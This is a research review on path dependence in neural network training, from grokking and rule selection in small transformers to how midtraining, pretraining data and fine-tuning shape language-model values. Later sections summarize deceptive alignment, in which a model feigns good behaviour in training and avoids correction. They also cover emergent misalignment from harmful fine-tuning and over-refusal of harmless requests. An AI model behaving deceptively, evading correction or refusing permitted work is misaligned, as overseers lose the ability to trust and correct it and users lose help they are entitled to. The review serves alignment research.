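On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function generalized about ten times as fast as ReLU networks, and the delay between memorizing and generalizing almost disappeared. The learned functions looked like sine waves, so the networks didn't need to approximate waves with straight segments. The speed-up doesn't account for the computation used to search for the activation function, which involves training many networks.

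Some networks with learned activation functions lost accuracy on the test pairs when training continued, whereas ReLU networks that had grokked stayed accurate. The learned functions thus affected both how quickly a solution appeared and how long it lasted. Teney and colleagues did not establish whether the networks with learned functions used a different algorithm, although sine-shaped neurons would probably need a different circuit.

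Teney and colleagues' experiment with images gives clearer evidence that an activation function can change the solution. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, and their accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then learned one activation function that favoured the digit and another that favoured the photograph, and each shifted the networks towards the intended part. But the networks that had shifted towards the photograph relied mainly on the digit again if training continued long enough.

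## Populations of networks trained on data that fit two rules

When training data fit two rules, researchers can tell which one a network has learned by testing it on inputs where the rules disagree. They can train a large population of networks on such training data and count how many follow each rule.

### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to label strings of brackets as true or false. (These are not the Li and colleagues who studied shuffled objects.) Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

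| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Training |
| ((() | False | False | Training |
| ))(( | True | False | Test only |

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so both rules fit the training data perfectly. The 1,000 test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were incorrectly nested. Li and colleagues scored the networks by the nesting rule, so a network that only counts parentheses gets 0% and one that checks nesting gets 100%.

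The population consisted of 270 transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, including none. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 runs, which paired five sets of starting weights with three orders of the training data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training.

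On the test strings, 66 networks scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, though only three networks rejected every string. A group of 18 gave almost identical answers that matched neither rule. Only 53% of the networks settled at an accuracy below 20% or above 80%, which was Li and colleagues' criterion for having converged on one of the two rules. These results are less clear-cut than the team's conclusion that networks either follow a rule or don't, with little in between.

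### Depth, weight decay and chance

Depth had a large effect. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, and 61 of the 90 scored 0%. Two-layer networks tended towards the nesting rule, and only 2% scored below 20%. Three-layer networks varied most, with 20 of the 90 scoring below 10% and 13 scoring at least 90%. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

Weight decay made the networks' behaviour more uniform, but the rule it favoured depended on depth. It increased the preference for counting in one-layer and three-layer networks, and for nesting in two-layer networks. A possible explanation, consistent with the theory of circuit efficiency, is that the size of the weights each rule needs depends on the number of layers. If one rule were simpler regardless of depth, weight decay should favour it in all three cases.

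Li and colleagues also compared runs that differed only in their random starting weights or only in the random order of the data. Accuracy on the test strings often varied by 10 percentage points or more between such runs, and by over 90 in the most extreme case. Starting weights and data order had about the same influence.

The studies that varied architecture lacked this comparison. Here, networks with the same design, data and settings could behave in nearly opposite ways on new inputs, so path dependence affected their behaviour as well as their internal workings. However, longer training might have made some of the runs more alike, because networks that learned nesting often settled on it long after they had mastered the familiar strings.

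### An early heuristic that survives unseen

The 18 networks that followed neither rule based their answer only on the first bracket: true if it was an opening bracket and false if it was a closing one. About 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket, so these networks scored about 55%.

Checking only whether a string starts with an opening bracket gives the right answer on about 75% of the training data, because every correctly nested string starts with one and so do about half of the others. But these networks had at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so they must have used something better there. They relied on the first bracket only when the strings were unfamiliar.

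Li and colleagues suggest that a circuit for the heuristic forms early in training, and that the network later learns to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. They call this leftover a vestigial circuit. All 18 networks had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the networks with those settings. With weight decay, every one-layer network ended up counting, as expected if weight decay removes circuits that no longer help. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had also passed through a phase with about 55% accuracy on the test strings. In the few checkpoints saved during that phase, their individual answers almost always matched the first-bracket heuristic.

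The evidence for the heuristic is strong, but the vestigial circuit is still a hypothesis because the team did not find it in the weights. Either way, accuracy on familiar strings did not show that these networks would treat new strings differently from the networks that counted.

### Turning statements into questions

Linguists have long used a similar test for grammar. English speakers turn "The cat does chase the birds that don't sing" into a question by moving "does" to the front. This fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The cat that doesn't hunt does sleep". The hierarchical rule correctly gives "Does the cat that doesn't hunt sleep?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't the cat that hunt does sleep?"

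Several early studies trained transformers on questions that fit both rules and concluded that they learn the linear one. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, showed that those studies had stopped training too soon. When accuracy on familiar questions levelled off, average accuracy on the questions that separate the rules was below 40%. With much longer training, it rose to between 80% and 90%. They named this delayed change structural grokking. Unlike grokking in modular addition, structural grokking replaces one general rule with another.

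Murty and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of five depths, from two to ten layers. Most seeds learned the hierarchical rule at intermediate depths, but few or none did at the shallowest and deepest. The bracket networks showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with two-layer networks favouring nesting more than one- or three-layer networks.

The training objective also affects which rule networks learn. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five objectives on five grammatical tasks. Only language modelling, which trains a network to predict every word of the statement as well as the question, produced high accuracy on all the tasks. Networks trained to predict only the question, or only the choice of auxiliary, often learned the linear rule or behaved inconsistently. Even with language modelling, accuracy on English questions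 averaged about 75%, because only some seeds reached 100%.

### How the mix of sentences selects a rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced much of this variation to the training data. The data for this task contain statements to turn into questions and other statements that the network only has to copy. The questions always fit both rules, but the copied statements can include centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The cat that doesn't hunt does sleep". The other copied statements are right-branching, which means any extra clause comes at the end.

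Qin and colleagues changed only the statements that the networks were trained to copy, kept the questions the same, and used 50 random seeds for each version of the data. None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when the data had no centre-embedded statements, but the networks strongly favoured it when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. Copying a statement doesn't show how to form a question, so the effect was indirect. Training on parity similarly influenced which algorithm models learned for tracking shuffled objects.

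The team's explanation is that centre embedding makes word order a poor guide to the verb. In a right-branching sentence, a network can usually predict a verb from the words just before it. After an embedded clause, it has to connect the verb to a subject several words back, which is easier if it represents the sentence as a tree. A network that learns this representation for copying can also use it to form questions.

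Small changes in the mix of statements had large effects. Adding 1% right-branching statements to a set of centre-embedded ones made networks noticeably less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Networks trained with 99% right-branching statements consistently followed the linear rule. When Qin and colleagues removed the 1% that were centre-embedded, accuracy was about 25%, the level of random guessing, so the networks had learned neither rule.

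Intermediate mixes made individual runs unstable. Accuracy on the questions that separate the rules swung up and down, even while accuracy on familiar questions stayed at 100%. Qin and colleagues measured this with total variation, the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart:

total variation = (1/T) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here Accₜ is the accuracy at checkpoint t and T is the number of checkpoints. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of about 0.6, and a run that stays at 0% has a total variation of 0.

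In all five mixes tested, the stable runs ended at about 0% or 100% accuracy. With 10% right-branching statements, some stable runs ended near 0% and others near 100%, although their training data were the same. The unstable runs ended in between, at whatever accuracy they had when training stopped. Results therefore differ between seeds because stable runs can settle on different rules and unstable runs settle on neither.

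Qin and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between the rules. Ahuja and colleagues had already found that one network can contain both. They took a partly trained network and tested it on questions where the rules give different answers, counting the hierarchical rule's answer as correct. The network scored 30%. They then switched off some of its attention heads without changing any weights. The network scored 100% with one set of heads switched off and 0% with another, though in the second case it still answered questions like those in its training data perfectly. They could find both sets for most of training. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so choosing heads was not enough to create the rules. When they added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the linear rule.

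On the original data, all of Qin and colleagues' runs followed a similar course across random seeds until they had fitted the training examples, and by then every run followed the linear rule. The runs diverged only afterwards, when some switched to the hierarchical rule and others kept swinging between the two. The rule a network followed at that early point would not have predicted its final behavior.

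The variety of the copied sentences mattered as well as their type. Qin and colleagues measured diversity by the number of different grammatical structures, ignoring vocabulary. With only centre-embedded statements, they found three regimes:

| Different structures | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but without a general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable, with different results for different seeds |
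| 50 or more | Stable, with the hierarchical rule |

Networks trained on very few sentence structures applied the hierarchical rule to sentences like those they had copied and guessed on very different ones. The researchers suggest that data in the middle range are too varied to memorize but not varied enough to establish a general rule. The same three regimes appeared when the data favoured the linear rule.

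*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) offers theoretical support from a different task. It proves that a transformer trained with a particular procedure on sufficiently diverse data avoids a shortcut based on position, even though the shortcut fits the training data perfectly.

Diversity in the training data does not always make seeds agree. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the question experiment with 80 seeds per setting and trained for twice as long. Some networks learned the linear rule even when every copied statement favoured the hierarchical one. The team suggests that the data may still have lacked diversity. When 90% of the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The deeper networks applied a rule more consistently,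 but they did not all apply the same one, so the average accuracy of such a population can be a score that almost no network in it gets.

### Why single runs mislead

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, showed that a small change can alter the outcome of a run. Ootani trained a small transformer, with 11,856 parameters, on tasks such as addition modulo 10 and counted a run as grokking if its best accuracy on held-out questions reached 70%.

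Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Using four processor threads instead of one changes only this order. Ootani trained 300 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had the same starting weights, data and order of examples, but one was trained with one thread and the other with four. In 49 pairs, one network grokked and the other did not. Overall, 74 networks grokked with one thread and 81 with four, a difference well within chance. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome in 19 of 100 pairs, but the number of networks that grokked hardly changed, going from 86 to 85.

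The rounding therefore affected which networks grokked but had no detectable effect on how many did. Someone who saw only one of the 49 pairs might conclude that the number of threads controls grokking. Ootani's early results had suggested this, and also that graphics processors suppress grokking, but the paired runs contradicted both ideas.

Ootani describes a third false lead as another effect of relying on single runs, but it came from using too little training data. The network seemed unable to learn a task that combined two multiplications and an addition. All ten seeds failed when the training data covered about 8% of the possible questions, and running more seeds would not have corrected the mistake. At 40% coverage, the network learned the task almost perfectly. Weight decay had a similarly large effect on addition modulo 10, where 20% of seeds grokked without it, 90% at a strength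 of 0.1 and none at a strength of 1.

Seeds matter less when the settings strongly favour grokking. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained larger networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, and repeated ten of the 384 combinations of settings with five seeds each. The time networks took to generalize typically varied by about 8% between seeds, and by up to 18% near the boundary beyond which networks stop grokking. By contrast, doubling the share of the table used for training made networks generalize about four times as fast.

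Ootani's networks were probably close to such a boundary, since some seeds failed even at the best weight decay. Single runs are therefore most misleading near a boundary, and a researcher with only one run cannot tell how close it is. This makes single-seed results, such as LeDoux's for reshuffled data, weaker evidence.

### Separating causes from correlations

A population of networks shows how outcomes are distributed and which features tend to occur together, but it establishes causes only for the variables that the researchers set, such as depth, weight decay, the training objective or the mix of sentences. Qin and colleagues used the same 50 seeds for every mix, so they can attribute the differences between mixes to the sentences. The distribution also depends on which settings the researchers include. For example, a third of the bracket networks had only one layer, and with fewer of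 these, the share of networks that always counted would have been below 24%.

Attention patterns, by contrast, are products of training. Li and colleagues looked for heads that, at the end of a string, distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Such a head was a reliable sign of nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with one scored above 50% on the test strings, but only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had one.

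The team also tested predictions on networks that they had not used to fit the predictors. The score below is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is chance:

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
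| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were familiar, they predicted which rule a network had learned better than its attention patterns did. Predictions from the settings alone were close to chance when the settings were new, and attention patterns were then more useful.

In a second population, 79 networks trained to form questions shared the same settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary. Their figures imply that about 76% of the networks with such a head followed the hierarchical rule, compared with about 40% of those without one. The presence of such a head therefore helps predict which rule a network follows, which the shared settings cannot do, but the prediction is far from reliable for any one network.

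To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, the researchers made every head in the bracket networks attend equally to all earlier positions. They sorted the networks by how their heads had originally behaved on the test strings. Networks whose heads always favoured the faulty positions became less accurate with uniform attention, so these heads supported the nesting rule. Other heads switched between faulty and sound positions depending on how the string ended. Networks with these heads became more accurate, so the heads interfered with the nesting rule even though they were a sign of it.

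This reversal depends on how the researchers sorted the heads. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, removing the patterns tended to lower accuracy for both types. A quarter of the switching heads had changed their behaviour on the test strings. In the question-forming networks, disabling the predictive heads changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

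Patching can also test for a cause. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes. At the two largest sizes, all ten seeds learned to continue a repeated sequence, though at different times, while some of the smaller models never did. The ability usually appeared abruptly between two saved checkpoints. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one gave the earlier model most of the ability. This is good evidence that the earlier model lacked the ability because it lacked those patterns, but it does not explain why one seed acquires them early and another never does.

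## What the question means for the values of AI systems

Developers can reward an AI system for good behaviour only in situations that come up during training. Many different motives would produce that behaviour, just as counting brackets and checking their nesting both fit the strings seen in training. These motives can lead to different actions in new situations, and developers cannot safely test all of those. Early corrections could have a lasting effect if the course of training determines which motive a system ends up with; otherwise, later training may undo them.

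### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 essay, describes two extremes. With high path dependence, the outcome depends on which circuits form early, which vary from run to run. With low path dependence, similar runs reach the same solution regardless of the order in which the network learns things.

High and low path dependence each have advantages for alignment. Suppose researchers can confirm that a model answers questions honestly, but only while it is still simple enough to inspect. If path dependence is high, the model will probably remain honest as it becomes more capable, whereas if path dependence is low, later training may reorganize the model and make the early check worthless. But high path dependence also means that two laboratories with slightly different methods could produce models with different values.

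The essay divides path dependence into eight properties:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Variance across runs | Models trained with different seeds generalize differently or differ internally |
| Sensitivity to the setup | Small differences in how laboratories implement training change the final model |
| Distinct clusters | Models fall into a few separate types, with little in between |
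| Stability of clusters | A small nudge wears off, but a large one moves the model permanently to another type |
| Predictability from mid-training | A half-trained model shows what the finished one will be like |
| Sensitivity to early interventions | A few special examples early in training change the final model |
| Survival of circuits | Circuits that form early remain in the finished model |
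| No closed-form bias | No fixed score, such as circuit size, predicts which solution training will reach |

The essay offers no proof of its hypothesis that these properties tend to occur together, and experiments on small networks show that they can occur separately. Outcomes varied between runs in both the networks that formed questions and the language models that tracked shuffled objects, but early training predicted the outcome only in the language models.

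The essay gives grokking-like transitions as a possible cause of low path dependence. In one of its diagrams, early training seems to determine which of two competing features the network keeps, but a third component forms later and destroys both. A safety property that depended on one of the first two features would seem stable and then disappear.

Grokking in modular addition is only a partial example of this. Weight decay removes the memorized answers, but Swaroop's rebuilt networks showed that much of the general solution is already in place by the end of memorization. A sudden jump in test accuracy therefore does not show that training has discarded the network's early structure.

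### The argument about deceptive alignment

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* applies the distinction to the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Such a model behaves the same in training as one with the intended values, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from training behaviour alone.

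Hubinger compares three kinds of model that perform perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the developers' objective built in. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal and cooperates for the time being.

If path dependence is high, the most likely model is the one that training can reach in a few steps, each of which improves performance. Early in training, a model relies on rough proxies for its objective. In a game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge of the screen, for example, it may learn to move right. To become internally aligned, the model would need perfect proxies before it learned that it was in training. Hubinger considers this unlikely, because refining a proxy that already works fairly well adds little to performance, while learning about the world continues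 to improve it. Corrigible alignment requires a precise internal reference to what the developers want, which is also hard to learn. Deception requires only that the existing proxies become long-term goals. The model then performs well whatever its goals are, so training does little to correct them.

If path dependence is low, the route training takes does not affect the final model, so Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. The deceptive model can have a very simple goal and work out the developers' wishes from its knowledge of the world, so its weights need to specify less. But this extra reasoning makes it slower whenever it acts. The outcome depends partly on how strongly training favours simple models over fast ones.

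Hubinger considers deceptive alignment the default outcome of machine learning, but the argument is about idealized models. It does not measure how much of training goes to improving proxies and how much to learning about the world.

Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence and cites grokking as evidence, because the network reaches the exact solution whatever happened during the long wait. But Hubinger's criterion is whether the training path affects behaviour outside the training data, and a network that has learned the whole addition table answers every input correctly, so its behaviour there cannot vary. In the question-forming experiments, where the data allowed two general rules, a late transition occurred in some seeds and not in others. Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence is closer to the question of values. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on identical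 data, sometimes generalized very differently to new tasks.

### A property of the training process

In a comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Robert Kirk doubted that machine learning as a whole has high or low path dependence. He thought that some training processes probably have high path dependence and others don't, so developers could choose a process partly for this property. Hubinger agreed. Kirk also pointed out that low path dependence is hard to prove, because researchers would have to show that two models are equivalent on practically every input.

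Other commenters disagreed about what should count as path dependence. One described a small network that learned a different boundary between two classes if it first trained for about 100 steps with an L1 penalty. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps without the penalty. Another replied that this is not path dependence if ordinary random starts almost always lead to the same result. A training process can respond to a deliberate change in this way and still give nearly the same result from ordinary random starts. Developers can use the variation between ordinary runs to judge how far to trust a single run, and the response to a deliberate change to judge whether early intervention could work.

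### The same fine-tuning after different earlier training

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict large amounts of text, and post-training then shapes how it responds to users. Some developers add midtraining between the two, with documents that describe how the model should behave. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that such documents had already been shown, through a method called Model Spec Midtraining, to be able to shape what a model learns from later fine-tuning. They tested how robust this effect is.

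In one experiment, models assign trading crews to voyages in an invented world. A charter ranks the crews by qualifications and by how little work they have had recently, with no mention of cost. A profit-seeking dispatcher chooses the cheapest crews. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both groups then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice. The test used cases where the two conflicted.

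The main model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters and saw 190 million tokens of midtraining. Baines and colleagues also replaced 2% of the ambiguous examples, 164 in all, with examples that favoured the opposite motive:

| Midtraining | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that matched the midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
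| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the earlier documents determined which motive the model followed. Adding a few examples that distinguished the motives greatly weakened this effect, probably because the midtrained motive no longer fit all the data. Earlier training may therefore matter most where later data are ambiguous. The effect of the 2% did not show in ordinary conversation, where the two charter models in the table knew and endorsed the charter about equally, even though one of them usually ignored it when assigning crews.

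The earlier documents were less effective for rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. GLM-4.5-Air followed two charter clauses that appeared only in midtraining 53% of the time, compared with 19% after midtraining on unrelated text. The figures for a 27-billion-parameter model were 37% and 26%. In another model, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions with one seed, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The contrast between the two motives is far larger, and it recurred in other models and with other amounts of midtraining.

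In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied an earlier stage of training. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on text that differed in what it said about AI. One model had ordinary web text, and another had text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, about 1% of the text was added documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The model with ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for filtered text, 51% for added bad examples and 9% for added good ones.

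All four models then had identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary text chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with good examples. The model with bad examples, which had earlier done worse than the one with ordinary text, now did better. The post-training data mostly addressed misuse by users, not the deception and power-seeking in the test, which may have helped the earlier differences persist. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, too much for the team to repeat them with other seeds.

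### Changing only the order

These two studies changed both the training material and when it appeared in training. Isolating the effect of order requires training models on the same material in different sequences. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) did this with a one-billion-parameter language model.

Copies of a partly pretrained model were trained on different texts for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy was trained on web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. Every copy then had the same supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers. Afterwards, these two copies scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

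The two copies diverged during the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After DPO, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 in the copy trained on safety text. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task had a similar effect. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in one and 6.1 in the other.

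For the test of order, two copies read the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. The table gives the fall in refusals during DPO, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests:

| Test set | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The order of the texts clearly mattered, but the most recent text had more effect than the earliest. When the safety text came first, the copies lost about as many refusals as copies that were never given it. This is path dependence, but it offers little support for the hope that early interventions last.

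The effect also shrank as the safety text became a smaller part of the model's training. When the same 500 million tokens of safety text followed 49 billion other tokens, they reduced the fall in refusals by 9.1 points. The reduction was 3.0 points after 504 billion tokens, with wide variation between seeds, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The copy trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests than the copy trained on web text, so the trait that survived was a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgment about harm.

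Tice and colleagues found that timing mattered less. They got almost the same benefit when they added the good examples only in the last 1% of the models' training before post-training. After post-training, these models chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that saw good examples throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many tokens of added documents, so this comparison does not isolate timing either.

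### When later training preserves earlier values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' values by their positions on controversial subjects. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions quickly, although neither of the two datasets used was meant to teach political positions. When a Llama model with three billion parameters was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a collection of synthetic instructions, made it more supportive of immigration instead.

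Preference optimization with two standard datasets usually had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the small changes mainly to the datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style but rarely in the position they take.

To test this, they built 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO now raised support on immigration by as much as 53 points, whereas a method called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changed it by no more than 2. PPO maximizes

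expected reward − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start of this stage, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that change. A large β kept the model's positions close to where they started, and a smaller β let them change more. This supports Kirk's view that path dependence is a property of the training process, because developers who use PPO build some of it into the objective. Bhatia and colleagues always put supervised fine-tuning first, so they did not test whether reversing the stages would change the outcome.

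Earlier training can also leave traces that current behaviour doesn't reveal. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a "rehearsal priming effect", in which a model whose safe behaviour has weakened relearns it much faster than it first learned it. The earlier training affects the speed of relearning, not the final result. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that DPO training with a high β caused a loss in the model's abilities, not its values, and that the loss persisted when β was lowered.

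### A penalty that selects a narrow solution

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful answers in one field can make it behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model that learns to give bad medical advice might have learned a narrow rule about medicine or a broad tendency to be harmful. Both fit the training examples but lead to different answers to questions outside medicine.

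*Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* describes an attempt to make a model learn the narrow rule. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers then added a KL penalty to the training for changing its answers in other fields. The best of the resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

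When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, models that had learned the narrow rule became broadly misaligned. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually produced the narrow rule. The current objective therefore determined the outcome in both cases, as it did when Sager and colleagues switched networks to credit equalization.

The broad rule also fitted the medical examples better, with smaller changes to the weights, and its performance fell more slowly when the researchers added noise. One researcher suggested that the narrow rule does worse because the model must first recognize that a question is medical. Suppose a broadly misaligned model always gives the harmful word in the training answer a probability of 80%. A narrowly misaligned model gives it 90% when it recognizes the medical context, but 0.1% in the one case out of 50 when it doesn't. The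 loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the broad model has the lower average loss, 0.223 compared with 0.241, even though the narrow model usually gives the word a higher probability. A commenter objected that language models should have little trouble recognizing medical questions, and the team had not yet tested the explanation.

A weak penalty could give a false impression of success. Some models had learned the broad rule too weakly to give misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning.

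In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a less harmful solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, which set the size of the training steps over time. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate, which might have moved the model from one solution to another. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model that fitted the training data equally well. This suggests that the solution reached in this fine-tuning stage depends little on the path training takes, but all the runs used the same dataset and starting model.

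The starting model did influence the result. Zhang and colleagues used its internal activity before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment across test questions afterwards. Fine-tuning can therefore give consistent results from one starting model, while the outcome of training as a whole still depends on the earlier stages.

### What small networks can stand in for

The closest equivalent of a value in a small network is the rule that determines its answers where the training data don't settle the answer. Examples are counting or nesting in the bracket networks, and the charter or the profit motive in the dispatching experiment.

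The clock and the pizza are a weaker stand-in because they agree on every input. Two AI systems that differed only in this way would make the same choice in every situation, so neither could be more dangerous than the other while their weights stayed fixed. Deceptive alignment is a concern because the model's behaviour could change after training. If different seeds or earlier training led to different addition algorithms, that would show that a network's mechanism can depend on its history, but not that its values can. The conference talk *Same features, different encodings* compares grokking with steady learning on modular addition and two other tasks. As its title indicates, it is about this internal kind of path dependence.

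Internal differences can still affect behaviour once training resumes. The copies that Lu and colleagues compared scored almost the same after supervised fine-tuning and then lost different amounts of their refusal behaviour. The small and large addition circuits that Sager and colleagues produced also learned subtraction at different speeds. Researchers can check that two modular addition networks agree on every possible input before retraining them, whereas the language models matched only on a limited set of tests and may already have differed elsewhere.

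Random starting weights are a poor analogy for pretraining. They give some frequencies a slight lead, whereas pretraining gives a language model detailed knowledge, possibly including the general idea of harmful behaviour that emergent misalignment seems to draw on. A network that learns parity before learning to track shuffled objects is a better analogy, because the earlier task provides a component that the later solution can use.

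Starting weights may also matter less for values than they do in modular addition, because competing values may not be as evenly matched as single frequencies are. Broad misalignment fitted the medical examples better than the narrow rule did, and a model that started with the narrow rule did not keep it. Evidence about early influence on values has to come from cases where the alternatives differ in how well they fit the data or in how large their weights must be.

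Small networks trained on a fixed table also lack a feedback loop found in reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect which examples and rewards it receives next. An early habit can therefore produce the data that reinforce it. A commenter on the 2022 essay expected this loop to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems. Hubinger's account of deception involves a related loop, in which a model uses its knowledge of training to avoid correction, but a network that adds modulo 113 has no such knowledge.
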